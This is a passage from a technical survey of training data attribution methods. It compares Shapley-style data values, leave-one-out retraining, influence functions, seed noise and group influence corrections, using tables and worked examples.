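Kwon and Zou tested these scores using logistic regression on 15 datasets, with 200 training examples and 200 validation examples each. They flipped 10% of the labels in both sets, so the validation accuracy was noisy too. In a separate test, they trained a new classifier on a quarter of the training examples, sampled with probability proportional to their scores. They excluded examples with negative or zero scores. The table shows the averages over the 15 datasets.

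| Score | Average number of others in the context | F1 for flipped labels | Accuracy with selected quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts of exactly one other | 1 | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta Shapley (16, 1) | 12 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | 40 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley value | 100 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 4) | 159 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Beta Shapley (1, 16) | 187 | 0.228 | – |
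| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random selection | – | – | 0.722 |

Leave-one-out's F1 is slightly below 0.182, the score from flagging every example. The quarter of the examples it selected was also much worse than a random quarter, probably because it excluded many useful examples by scoring them zero or less. Scores based on small contexts did far better on both tests, but the differences among the top three rows are small.

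The best weights also depend on the task. When Kwon and Zou added examples to a random starting set of ten, Beta Shapley (16, 1) improved accuracy fastest. When they removed the lowest-scoring examples from the full set, Shapley values did slightly better than the other scores. Kwon and Zou's explanation is that removal starts from a large set, and the Shapley value gives full weight to an example's effect in large sets.

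Real labelling mistakes are harder to find than random flips. Kwon and Zou tested the scores on known errors in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, using ten pairs of classes that people often confuse. Beta Shapley (16, 1) was again the best of the data scores, but its F1 was only 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors it reached 0.307, compared with 0.273 for a method that looks for labels contradicted by a model's predicted probabilities. When an annotator mistakes a maple for an oak, the picture is probably unclear, whereas a random flip often puts an obviously wrong label on a clear picture.

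### Contexts with one other example, and with none

The smallest context is not necessarily the best for finding wrong labels, even if small contexts are better than large ones. In Kwon and Zou's analysis, the single-item gain has no noise, because there are no other examples whose choice could affect it. But a score must also differ between correct and flipped examples, and having no noise doesn't guarantee that, since a score that is the same for every example has no noise either.

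An invented dataset shows how leave-one-out scores and single-item gains can both fail. It has 200 examples of two classes, 100 at x = 1 and 100 at x = −1, with ten labels flipped in each group. The utility is the accuracy of logistic regression on a balanced test set with correct labels, and the utility with no training data, v(∅), is 50%. The table gives average marginal contributions in percentage points.

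| Other examples in the context | Correctly labelled example | Flipped example |
|---|---|---|
| None (single-item gain) | 0 | 0 |
| One | 22.6 | −2.5 |
| All 199 (leave-one-out) | 0 | 0 |

A classifier trained on one example predicts that example's label everywhere and is right half the time, whether or not the label is correct. Removing one example from the full set never changes the majority label at either place, so accuracy stays at 100%.

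Correct and flipped examples contribute differently in contexts with one other example. Suppose a correctly labelled example is at x = 1. Of its 199 possible partners, 90 are correct examples of the other class, and adding the example to any one of them raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. The remaining partners either have the same label or lie in the same place, so accuracy stays at 50%. The average contribution is 90 × 50/199, or 22.6 points. A flipped example never raises accuracy, and pairing it with any of the 10 flipped examples of the other class gives a classifier that is wrong everywhere.

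Kwon and Zou compared eight scores but did not include the single-item gain. The closest score they tested uses contexts of exactly one other example. It was the best score on two of the 15 datasets, but they report that training often failed with so little data. When labels are balanced, about half of all pairs have the same label, and a classifier trained on such a pair has no classes to separate.

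The single-item gain can also do well on a flip test simply by flagging every example with the less common label. Suppose 70% of both the training patients and the test patients in the heart-disease example are healthy, and 10% of the 1,000 training labels are wrong. The gain is lower for every patient labelled sick, so a rule based on it would flag all 340 of them. Seventy of these are healthy patients with the wrong label, which gives an F1 of 0.32, about twice what flagging 340 patients at random would give. But the rule uses only the diagnosis from each patient's record, and it misses all 30 sick patients labelled healthy.

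The single-item gain could be more informative for a pretrained model. If the model already classifies well, training it briefly on one wrongly labelled example would tend to make it worse, while training it on a correctly labelled one would do little harm. The results for classifiers trained from scratch therefore do not rule out using the single-item gain in fine-tuning.

### Rankings that survive noise

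When training involves random choices, the utility is noisy. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 images in five runs with different random seeds and compared how each run ranked the examples. The average rank correlation between runs, where 1 means identical order, was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. For leave-one-out and Shapley values, fewer than 10% of the examples ranked in the top half in any one run stayed there in all five.

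Wang and Jia then asked which scoring rule tolerates the most noise before two examples' ranking reverses. They considered pairs in which one example is better than the other by at least τ, on average, at every context size. A rule's safety margin is the smallest change to the utilities that could reverse the order of such a pair, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over all 2ⁿ subsets.

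The order of two leave-one-out scores depends on only two utilities, v(N∖{i}) and v(N∖{j}), so changing those two can reverse it. By Wang and Jia's formulas, the Shapley value's safety margin against such changes is 5.8 times that of leave-one-out with ten examples, and the Banzhaf value's is 16 times. For n examples, the Banzhaf value's margin is 2^(n/2−1) times that of leave-one-out, the largest for any rule that averages marginal contributions with weights depending only on context size. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so the order doesn't depend on a small group of them.

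The single-item gain is no better than leave-one-out by this criterion. The order of two gains also depends on two utilities, v({i}) and v({j}), and Wang and Jia's formula gives the same margin when applied to the empty context. Their argument is therefore a reason to use many contexts, whereas Kwon and Zou's is a reason to use small ones. They differ because Kwon and Zou consider noise from the choice of training data, while Wang and Jia allow any error in the measured utilities, including the worst case.

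The exponential advantage of Banzhaf values assumes one can evaluate every subset, but they still have an advantage with a limited number of training runs. Wang and Jia train on random subsets that include each example with probability one half. They estimate an example's Banzhaf value as the average utility of the subsets that contain it minus the average utility of those that don't, so every run helps score every example.

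Suppose there are m training runs in total, and the training noise in each has standard deviation σ. Leave-one-out can train on each of its n reduced training sets only m/n times, so the difference between two scores has noise of about σ√(2n/m). For Banzhaf values, this noise is about σ√(8/m), which is about 16 times smaller with 1,000 examples. But Banzhaf estimates also vary with which subsets are drawn, even if training involves no randomness.

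Wang and Jia also ran the flip test with neural networks on 13 datasets. They flipped 10% of the labels and flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest scores. Random flagging would give an F1 of 0.10. Averaged over the datasets, leave-one-out scored 0.12, Banzhaf values 0.33 and Shapley values 0.35. Banzhaf values were the best on six datasets, the most of any method, but their stable rankings would suggest a stronger result. Banzhaf values did better when the scores determined how often each example was used in training, giving the highest accuracy, alone or tied, on 11 of the 13 datasets.

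In OpenDataVal, Jiang and colleagues found that Banzhaf values were no better than random at detecting flipped labels. They used logistic regression, where training randomness is usually small, so the Banzhaf value's robustness to it could help little. They also estimated the values for 1,000 examples from only 1,000 training runs, so the choice of subsets may have made the estimates too noisy.

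## Leave-one-out in neural networks whose training is random

Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and which units dropout switches off at each step. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Changing the seed produces a different network from the same data, and can change the outcome more than removing one example does. Wang and Jia found a rank correlation of about 0.001 between leave-one-out scores from different CIFAR-10 runs, which suggests that scores from single runs can be almost entirely noise.

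The leave-one-out score therefore has two possible meanings. Let v(S, s) be the outcome from the items in S with seed s. Then

score of i in run s = v(N, s) − v(N∖{i}, s)

average score of i = the mean of this difference over all seeds

The average score suits someone choosing data for future training runs. The score in one run suits someone explaining a network that already exists.

### How many runs one score takes

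Suppose the outcome varies between seeds with standard deviation σ, and the average score of an example is δ. We train R pairs of networks, one with the example and one without, using the same seed within each pair. If the two outcomes in a pair have correlation r, their difference has standard deviation σ√(2(1−r)), and averaging over R pairs divides this by √R. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, δ must be about 2.8 times the result. This gives

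R ≈ 15.7 (1−r) (σ/δ)²

| Size of the effect | Pairs needed if r = 0 | Pairs needed if r = 0.9 | Pairs needed if r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ/10 | 1,570 | 157 | 16 |
| σ/30 | 14,100 | 1,410 | 141 |
| σ/100 | 157,000 | 15,700 | 1,570 |

Suppose accuracy varies by 0.2 percentage points between seeds and an example adds 0.02 points, as in the first row. With r = 0, a single pair would give the score the wrong sign 47% of the time.

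Sharing seeds helps only if the two networks stay similar during training. If they start from random weights, one changed batch may make them diverge widely, so r can be close to zero. Briefly fine-tuning a pretrained model should give a higher r.

Every example can be compared against the same full-data runs, so scoring n examples takes R(n+1) runs. With 1,000 examples and 157 seeds, that is 157,157 runs. Testing all 1,000 examples for real effects also requires a stricter significance level to avoid false alarms, which roughly triples R. The effect of one example shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so if the seed noise stays the same, ten times as much data requires a hundred times as many pairs of runs per example.

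The single-item gain can avoid this randomness. If the starting model is pretrained and training uses no dropout, nothing is left to randomise, because one item has only one possible order. With random starting weights, the gain still has to be averaged over seeds.

### Five reasons why influence estimates differ from retraining

In neural networks, influence estimates often match leave-one-out retraining poorly. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the mismatch into five parts. The paper shifted the debate from how accurate influence estimates are to what they estimate. The table shows the five parts, as listed on Bau Lab's course page *Importance of training data points*.

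| Source of mismatch | Leave-one-out retraining | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Begins from fresh weights | Begins from the trained weights |
| Proximity | Lets the weights end up anywhere | Uses damping, which penalises distance from the trained weights |
| Unfinished training | Does not need a minimum | Assumes the trained weights are at a minimum |
| Linearisation | Gives the full effect of removal | Extends a straight line from the full set |
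| Equation solving | Has no such step | Solves for H⁻¹∇L(test) only approximately |

Bae and colleagues found that influence estimates are often a good approximation to something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes a change made to the finished network. Let θ̂ be the trained weights and z the example to remove. The new weights minimise

(1/n) Σ D(zⱼ, θ) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

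D(zⱼ, θ) measures how far the output on training example j has moved from the trained network's output. For squared error, it is the squared difference between the two outputs. The middle term pushes the loss on z up, which offsets z's share of the training loss. The last term keeps the weights close to θ̂. The response is the resulting change in the weights, or in a prediction.

Without the middle term, θ̂ is the best choice, because D and the penalty are never negative and are both zero there. This holds even if training stopped early, so the definition removes the problem of unfinished training by comparing outputs with those of the trained network instead of with the labels.

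In linear or logistic regression trained to its minimum, the new weights are exactly those of a model retrained without z, provided λ matches the penalty used in training. The slopes of the training losses cancel at the minimum, so the sum of the D terms and the penalty equals the original objective plus a constant. This step requires outputs that are linear in the weights, which is true of both models if logistic regression's output is taken before it is converted into a probability. A neural network's outputs are not linear in its weights, so its proximal response can differ from leave-one-out even if the network uses squared error and has reached a minimum.

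Influence estimates closely match the proximal response, which already starts at the trained weights, includes the penalty and allows for unfinished training. Most of the estimates' mismatch with retraining therefore probably comes from these three factors, and little of it from linearisation or approximate solving.

### Whether the proximal response is useful

Someone who asks whether a network relied on an example usually wants to know what would have happened without it. A close match to the proximal response is not enough to answer that question. Suppose an example helped a network learn a skill early in training, and later examples maintained it. Retraining without the example might produce a network that lacks the skill, while a small change to the finished network would leave the skill intact. The online post *If influence functions are not approximating leave-one-out* asks what influence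 functions are then good for.

Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding influential or mislabelled examples, do not depend on exact retraining. This is reasonable when a separate test can check the result. In Koh and Liang's spam experiment, for instance, influence estimates helped find reversed labels quickly, which would have been useful even if the estimates predicted retraining poorly. The reply is weaker when someone wants to know whether deleting an example would have prevented a particular behaviour.

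Another reply is that a small change to the finished network can still show how it generalises. If lowering the weight of one example changes the network's answer to a very different question, the example and the question must share something in the finished network. This does not explain how the network came to be that way, so the example that taught the early skill would still get too little credit.

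A third reply is to dispute the evidence against influence functions. If retraining is noisy, a method could accurately predict the average effect of removing a data point and still fail to match any single retrained network.

### What remains after averaging over many runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument by treating a trained network as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the dataset. Removing an example changes the distribution slightly, and an attribution method should predict that change. The paper concludes that leave-one-out has a low signal-to-noise ratio but is not broken.

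To test this, they trained a small network with three hidden layers of 128 units for 580 steps to predict the strength of concrete. They removed one example at a time, retrained with many seeds, and recorded the output for one test sample. They predicted the effect of each removal with unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example's weight through every training step.

For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to zero. When both were averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. The runs on the full and reduced datasets used independent seeds, so the result did not depend on pairing the runs.

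This is good evidence that near-zero correlation in single runs can hide a real effect. But it comes from one test sample and a small network, and the method was unrolled differentiation rather than influence functions. Measuring the averages also takes hundreds of training runs for each removed example, which is impractical for large models.

An average can also hide effects of removing an example. In an artificial regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point changed the average prediction the most. Removing another changed the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between seeds. This second point would have a modest average leave-one-out score, even though including it makes predictions more consistent.

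A group's effect on the average output can be almost unrelated to its effect on the output's variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed 20 random groups from the concrete data and from MNIST, then ranked the groups by each effect. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their groups for concrete and 11% for MNIST, while unrelated rankings would share 10%. Most of the methods they tested predicted changes in variance poorly, with the exception of unrolled differentiation.

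### A leave-one-out test on a language model

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger leave-one-out test with GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Its method approximates influence estimates by storing a compressed version of each training example's gradient. The paper compares this method with LoGRA, an earlier one that compresses gradients by random projection but does not then break them into small factors.

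The training set contained 1,024 text sequences. Before computing any scores, Li and colleagues chose 50 sequences at random to remove one at a time. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full set and 50 models that each left out a different one of the chosen sequences, which took 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Testing all 1,024 sequences this way would have taken 51,250 runs.

To keep the paired runs similar, Li and colleagues gave runs with the same seed the same starting weights, data order and batches, and trained without dropout. Removing a sequence left its batch with seven sequences instead of eight, so the later batches did not shift. The outcome was the loss on each of 487 validation sequences. For each of these, they averaged the effects and the influence estimates over the 50 seeds, then calculated the rank correlation across the 50 removals.

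| Method | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LoRIF | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.408 |
| LoGRA | 0.365 | 0.353 to 0.377 |

Both methods clearly capture some of the average effect of removing one sequence. Li and colleagues chose the removals at random, so their result, unlike Koh and Liang's checks, isn't limited to sequences with extreme scores. But at a correlation of 0.4, the ranking of individual examples can still contain large errors.

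The intervals are too narrow because Li and colleagues calculated them by resampling only the 487 validation sequences, not the 50 seeds or the 50 removed sequences. All the validation sequences were evaluated on the same 2,550 models, so an unlucky set of seeds would affect many of them together. The influence estimates also came from the same 50 full-data models used to measure the effects, so some of the agreement may disappear with new seeds.

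### How seed noise lowers a measured correlation

Noise can also make an attribution method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) calculated the size of this effect on the linear datamodeling score in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. This standard test removes random groups of training examples, retrains the model without each group, and correlates the predicted outcomes with the actual ones. In their experiments, each group was half of the data.

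Let F be the average outcome after a given removal, with variance σ_F² across removals. One retrained model adds seed noise with variance σ_ε². Averaging R seeds reduces the noise variance to σ_ε²/R. If the noise is independent of the predictions, it does not change their covariance with the outcome, but it does increase the variance in the denominator of the correlation. So

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R), where λ = σ_ε²/σ_F²

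With λ = 3 and one seed, a perfect method would have a measured correlation of only 0.5. Testing more removals would not help, because the formula gives the limit of the measured correlation as the number of removals grows.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a language model on QNLI (a question-answering dataset) and GPT-2 on WikiText-2. We can use their figures to roughly estimate λ when only one example is removed. If the effects of examples add up, the variance in outcomes from removing a random half of n examples is n/4 times the variance from removing one. With the same seed noise, λ is then n/4 times as large for leave-one-out.

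| Task | Training examples | λ, half removed | Share of true correlation with 5 seeds | Estimated λ, one removed | Share of true correlation with 50 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3.43 | 77% | 43,000 | 3% |
| QNLI | 50,000 | 0.19 | 98% | 2,400 | 14% |
| WikiText-2 | 4,656 | 0.39 | 96% | 450 | 32% |

The last two columns are only a guide, since effects do not simply add up and an example may matter more when the model trains on half the data than on all of it. They still show why a method can do well when half the data is missing and appear useless when only one example is missing. LoRIF's test used a much smaller training set and paired seeds, so noise probably lowered its correlations less than the WikiText-2 row suggests. Those correlations still probably understate how well the methods would match perfectly measured averages.

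Vary and colleagues also show how to correct for the noise. They train at least two models with different seeds for each removal, estimate σ_ε² from the differences between them, and subtract its contribution from the observed variance. This method reproduced the result of a standard five-seed test at the same accuracy with two to five times fewer training runs.

The correction helps much less for leave-one-out. With λ = 1,000 and two seeds, the real effects would make up only about 0.2% of the observed variance, so a small error in the noise estimate could be larger than the variance from the real effects. The bound that Vary and colleagues prove on the error of their corrected estimate also grows with λ/R.

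Testing only a few removals introduces a separate bias, because the usual rank correlation is, on average, slightly too close to zero in small samples. Vary and colleagues remove this bias with a known formula. On CIFAR-10, the corrected correlation from 32 removals was as accurate as the uncorrected one from 96. For 50 removals and a true correlation of 0.4, the bias is less than 0.01 if outcomes are normally distributed, as they assume, so it matters little in LoRIF's test.

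### Differentiating through one training run

If the aim is to explain one existing network, we can fix its seed and ask how that same run would have gone without the example. Training is then a fixed sequence of calculations, and we can differentiate through it. Take a network with one parameter, trained by gradient descent with step size η. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameter after t steps changes as example z loses weight. Then r₀ = 0 and

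rₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηhₜ)rₜ + ηgₜ

where hₜ is the curvature of the average training loss and gₜ is the slope of the loss on z. The first part carries forward the change from earlier steps. The second adds the pull that z would have exerted at this step. Removing z changes the final parameter by about r/n. If each step uses a small batch, the second part appears only when the batch contains z.

If g and h stay constant, after t steps

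rₜ = (g/h)[1 − (1 − ηh)ᵗ]

As t grows, this approaches g/h, the influence function's estimate, but more slowly when the curvature h is smaller. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the response reaches 99.5% of g/h after 50 steps. With h = 0.01, it reaches only 5%, so the influence function overstates the response by a factor of about 20. An influence estimate thus gives the response after training has converged in every direction, even the flattest.

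Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with many parameters and randomly chosen batches. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and training settles into a local minimum, the response approaches the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof needs several smoothness conditions but does not require a unique minimum. On the concrete data, the correlation between the predictions of influence functions and those of differentiation through training rose to about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions contributed very little. The theorem connects the two methods but does not establish that either predicts actual retraining, because both still rely on a linear approximation.

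Following r forwards requires a separate calculation for every training example. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) works backwards instead. It starts with the slope of the test outcome at the final parameters and carries it back through the training steps, multiplying by (1 − ηhₜ) at each step in the one-parameter case. At each step, the examples in the batch receive credit equal to ηgₜ times the slope carried back to that point. One pass forwards through training and one backwards therefore score every training example for one test case, and each further test case needs another backward pass.

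The backward pass needs the network's parameters at every step, and storing them all would take too much memory for a long run. *GUILD* (2026), which uses MAGIC to choose training data for imitation learning, describes storing only a few intermediate networks and rerunning the steps between them to recover the others. For a run of 10,000 steps, one could store every hundredth network and rebuild the rest a hundred at a time. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), the whole calculation takes about as much computation as training itself and has predicted the effects of removing data almost perfectly.

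The method can fail on long training runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the calculation produced numbers too large for the computer to store when it covered the whole training run of a model with 86 million parameters. Limiting the size of the gradients during the backward calculation prevented this, but the predictions then correlated at only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. For a model with 152 million parameters, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.99 when the calculation covered only 100 training steps from an intermediate checkpoint.

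Repeated multiplication can explain the difference. If each step back enlarges the slope by 1%, it grows 2.7 times over 100 steps and about 10⁴³ times over 10,000, which is too large for ordinary 32-bit numbers. With a slope that large, a tiny change in the data would also lead training to a very different result, so a straight line would predict that result badly even with perfect arithmetic. Ilyas and Engstrom's method also requires training to respond smoothly to changes in the examples' weights.

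Fixing the seed removes the noise, but the score still depends on which seed was chosen. It is exact only for that run, and the same example might help in one run and hurt in another. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging perfect single-run predictions over many seeds would give perfect predictions of the average outcome. The reverse is not true, because a method could predict the average perfectly without predicting the outcome for any particular network.

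### Further training from the final model

One can also train the finished network a little more without the example. Koh and Liang checked their convolutional network this way, and this method is closer to the proximal response than full retraining is. Extra training changes the network even when no example is removed, so a fair test needs a second copy that continues training on the full data for the same number of steps and in the same order. The score is the difference in outcome between the two copies.

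This takes far less computation than retraining, but a short continuation may not undo what the network has learned from the example. In the one-parameter model, if the network has finished training, the response to removing z follows the same formula for rₜ, with t counting only the extra steps. With η = 0.1 and h = 0.01, 50 extra steps would again produce only 5% of the eventual change. A small score may therefore mean that the example doesn't matter or that the extra training was too short.

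For models too large to retrain repeatedly, Li and colleagues use a shorter test called the tail-patch score. They take the training examples that a method ranks highest for a given text, train the finished model on them for one more step, and measure how much the probability of the text rises. On OLMo-3-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the average score was 0.99% for LoRIF, 0.55% for LoGRA and 0.14% for a method that picks examples with similar internal representations. Another language model rated the last method's highest-ranked examples as more relevant to the text than LoGRA's, but training on them raised the text's probability less.

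Gradient similarity scored only 0.41% on this test, although it might be expected to do best because it predicts the effect of one small training step. The low score suggests that the extra step was too large for the linear prediction or did not follow the plain gradient. In smaller experiments with GPT-2, methods with higher tail-patch scores also tended to better predict the results of retraining on random halves of the data, except for the method based on similar representations.

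The tail-patch score measures the effect of seeing an example again, whereas leave-one-out measures the effect of never having seen it. The two can differ greatly for an example the model has learned completely. The gradient of such an example is close to zero, so another training step on it changes almost nothing, even if the model would have failed without it.

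## Adding up single scores for groups of training examples

Questions about training data often concern groups, such as everything from one website or everything one annotator labelled. Researchers usually score a group by adding up its members' influence estimates. This follows from the influence formula, in which the estimated movement of the parameters is proportional to the sum of the removed examples' gradients. Once every example has a score, scoring a group takes only addition, and the group of k examples with the largest total consists of the k highest-scoring examples.

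The real effect of a group is not the sum of its members' single scores. In linear regression, choosing a pair by adding exact leave-one-out scores can give the wrong pair, because the effects of two points can amplify or cancel each other. Adding influence estimates introduces further error, because each estimate is a linear approximation, which tends to be less accurate for large groups.

### Removing copies and adding copies

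The three-point regression example shows whether the sum is too high or too low for duplicates. The full set contains A, its copy B, and C, and the test loss is 0.510. Changing the number of copies of A by m gives a utility of −25/(7 + m)². A's influence estimate is the slope at m = 0, which is 0.146.

| Change to the full set | Actual change in utility | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|
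| Remove A and B | −0.490 | −0.292 |
| Remove A | −0.184 | −0.146 |
| Add one copy of A | +0.120 | +0.146 |
| Add two copies | +0.202 | +0.292 |
| Add ten copies | +0.424 | +1.458 |

Each further copy helps less than the one before, so the curve bends downwards and its tangent lies above it on both sides. The sum therefore understates the damage from removing the copies and overstates the benefit of adding more. For ten copies, the predicted improvement is almost three times the entire test loss.

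The two errors affect different uses. Someone measuring how much a model depended on a source would underestimate its importance. When choosing new data, taking the highest scorers would select many examples that teach the model the same thing, since near-duplicates have nearly equal scores and rank highly together.

### Sums compared with retraining

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the approximation fail. For each of five datasets, they trained a logistic regression model, built 1,700 groups each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. Some groups shared a feature value or formed a cluster, some were random, and others contained the examples with the most positive or most negative influence on a test example.

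The researchers were surprised to find rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between the predicted and actual effects. This held for the prediction on a test example, the loss on that example, and the loss on the removed group. The predicted sizes of the effects were much less accurate and usually too small.

Part of the correlation probably comes from the range of group sizes. The largest groups had 100 times as many members as the smallest, and both the sum and the actual effect tend to grow with group size. A high rank correlation across such groups doesn't show that the sum could accurately rank groups of equal size.

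Koh and colleagues also tested groups that arise naturally. In one dataset, each group contained the texts labelled by one automatic rule for recognising that a chemical causes a disease. The rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual effects on overall test loss was 1. A rule's influence increased with the number of texts it labelled, but not with its accuracy. In another dataset, crowdworkers had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. When each group contained one worker's examples, the correlations were between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence.

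### The curvature that leaves with the group

To find out why the sums were too small, Koh and colleagues compared them with a Newton step that uses the curvature left after the group is removed, as the exact formula for linear regression does. On most of the logistic regression datasets, this step came close to the results of retraining, so most of the error in the sums came from ignoring the curvature lost with the group.

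When the group consists of c copies of one example, the correction has a simple form. Let h be the example's leverage, which in logistic regression includes the curvature of its loss. The change in a test prediction is then

Newton estimate = summed influence estimate / (1 − ch)

For A and B, ch is 2/7, so the Newton estimate is 1.4 times the sum, and this estimate equals the exact change in θ. As with the leverage of single examples, the sums still rank the groups correctly if ch is similar for every group. The ranking can be wrong when some groups contain nearly all the data that determines one direction of the parameters, because their ch is close to 1.

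Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets where this happened, and others where the influence and Newton estimates had opposite signs, so their theory does not guarantee the correlations they found on real data. Even for copies of a single example, the correction can be as large as 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalties in their experiments were weak enough to allow very different corrections, yet the real groups lay close to one curve. They left open why.

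The curvature of the test loss adds a second error. Removing a helpful group raises the test loss, and the loss gets steeper as it rises, so both errors make the sum too small. Removing a harmful group lowers the test loss, which flattens as it falls. The two errors then have opposite signs. This helps explain the one exception Koh and colleagues found, which was that their sums did not consistently understate the effect of groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

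### A score for each pair

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the error from the test loss. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ), where H is again the Hessian of the average training loss. Removing a group S moves the parameters by approximately u_S/n, where u_S is the sum of uᵢ over the group. The ordinary estimate multiplies this movement by the slope of the test loss. Heo and colleagues also include the test loss's curvature, H_f:

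rise in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀu_S + (1/2n²) u_SᵀH_f u_S

The second term expands into one contribution for every ordered pair of examples a and b in the group:

κ(a, b) = u_aᵀH_f u_b

Each pair of different examples appears twice, once in each order, so it adds κ(a, b)/n² to the loss. Each example also pairs with itself, adding κ(a, a)/(2n²).

Adding the group instead moves the parameters in the opposite direction. This reverses the sign of the first term but not the second, because the movement enters the second term twice. A positive κ therefore makes removal more harmful and addition less useful than the sum predicts, as with duplicates. The pair's interaction in the utility is bₐᵦ = −κ(a, b)/n², so a positive κ indicates redundancy and a negative κ indicates complementarity.

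### The sign of the pair score in logistic regression

For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to label 1 for example i. The gradient of the example's loss is (pᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ, which gives

uᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)H⁻¹xᵢ

Substituting this into the pair score separates the labels from the features:

κ(a, b) = (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b) × x_aᵀH⁻¹H_fH⁻¹x_b

The last factor measures how similar the two examples' features are in their effect on the test loss. The difference pᵢ − yᵢ is negative for label 1 and positive for label 0. If the features are similar enough for the last factor to be positive, two examples with the same label have a positive κ and are therefore redundant, while two with different labels have a negative κ and are complementary.

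Suppose two examples have identical features, the last factor is 1, and the model gives each label a probability of ½. Their pair score is +¼ if the labels agree and −¼ if they differ. Each example's score with itself is ¼ either way. Ignoring the factor 1/n², the second term is ½ if the labels agree. If they differ, it is 0, because the two examples move the parameters in opposite directions and their effects cancel.

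Heo and colleagues connect the negative score to the familiar idea that similar examples from different classes help a classifier learn where to draw its boundary. The formula supports only the narrower claim that either example alone would move the parameters in a way that adds to the curved part of the loss, and that the other example offsets this movement. Such a pair differs from a coded question and its key, which provide usable information only together.

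A similar factorisation holds for neural networks, with the gradient of the network's output in place of xᵢ. Heo and colleagues averaged κ for each pair of classes in three image datasets. The averages were highest when a class was paired with itself and lowest for different classes whose images looked alike.

### The earlier correction from Basu and colleagues

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, had corrected the other part of the approximation by expanding the trained parameters, instead of the test loss, to second order in the group's weight. This partly accounts for how adding or removing the group changes the training loss's curvature. The table applies both ideas to the running regression example.

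| Estimated change in utility | Remove A and B | Add two copies of A | Remove C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence estimates | −0.292 | +0.292 | +0.233 |
| With the test-loss correction | −0.333 | +0.250 | +0.207 |
| With the parameter correction | −0.375 | +0.208 | +0.367 |
| With both corrections | −0.416 | +0.167 | +0.340 |
| Actual change | −0.490 | +0.202 | +0.399 |

The parameter correction improves the estimate more than the test-loss correction does in every column. The test-loss correction makes the estimate for C worse, because it removes an error that had partly offset the error from the missing leverage correction. A complete second-order expansion needs both corrections and still leaves an error for changes this large.

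Heo and colleagues argue that the parameter correction is unreliable in neural networks. When a network has many possible solutions, its trained parameters may not vary smoothly with an example's weight, so their second derivative with respect to that weight can be erratic. The test loss, by contrast, is a smooth function of the parameters. They also note that Basu and colleagues found their own correction less accurate on non-linear models.

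### Groups of equal size

Heo and colleagues tested the corrections on six combinations of model and dataset: logistic regression on MNIST; a small network on MNIST, clothing images, concrete strength measurements and Parkinson's disease measurements; and a larger image classifier on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they formed 50 groups. Each group contained a randomly chosen example and the 399 others with the most similar model outputs, or 99 others for the small concrete dataset. They retrained the model from scratch without each group and compared the changes in average test loss with the estimates.

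These groups are a harder test for sums than those of Koh and colleagues, because size can't help to rank them and their members resemble one another. The rank correlation for summed influence estimates ranged from strong on MNIST to nearly zero on the hardest combinations. Adding the pair scores gave the highest correlation in all six combinations, improving it by up to 0.67. Adding Basu and colleagues' parameter correction to the pair scores either changed the correlation little or lowered it substantially.

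With 50 groups, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −0.28 and 0.28 in 95% of tests. The largest improvement is well outside that range, but small differences between methods could be due to chance. Seed noise should matter less here than in leave-one-out tests because the groups are large.

### Choosing data for fine-tuning

The pair scores also give a way to choose training examples one after another. If S contains the examples chosen so far, the estimated change in the test loss from adding example i is

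−(1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀuᵢ + (1/n²) u_SᵀH_f uᵢ + (1/2n²) uᵢᵀH_f uᵢ

The first term is the usual score, where lower is better. The second penalises an example for resembling those already in S, and the third penalises an example that would move the parameters a long way by itself. Heo and colleagues choose the example with the lowest total, update the second term for all the others, and repeat. Each update requires one inner product per candidate and no retraining.

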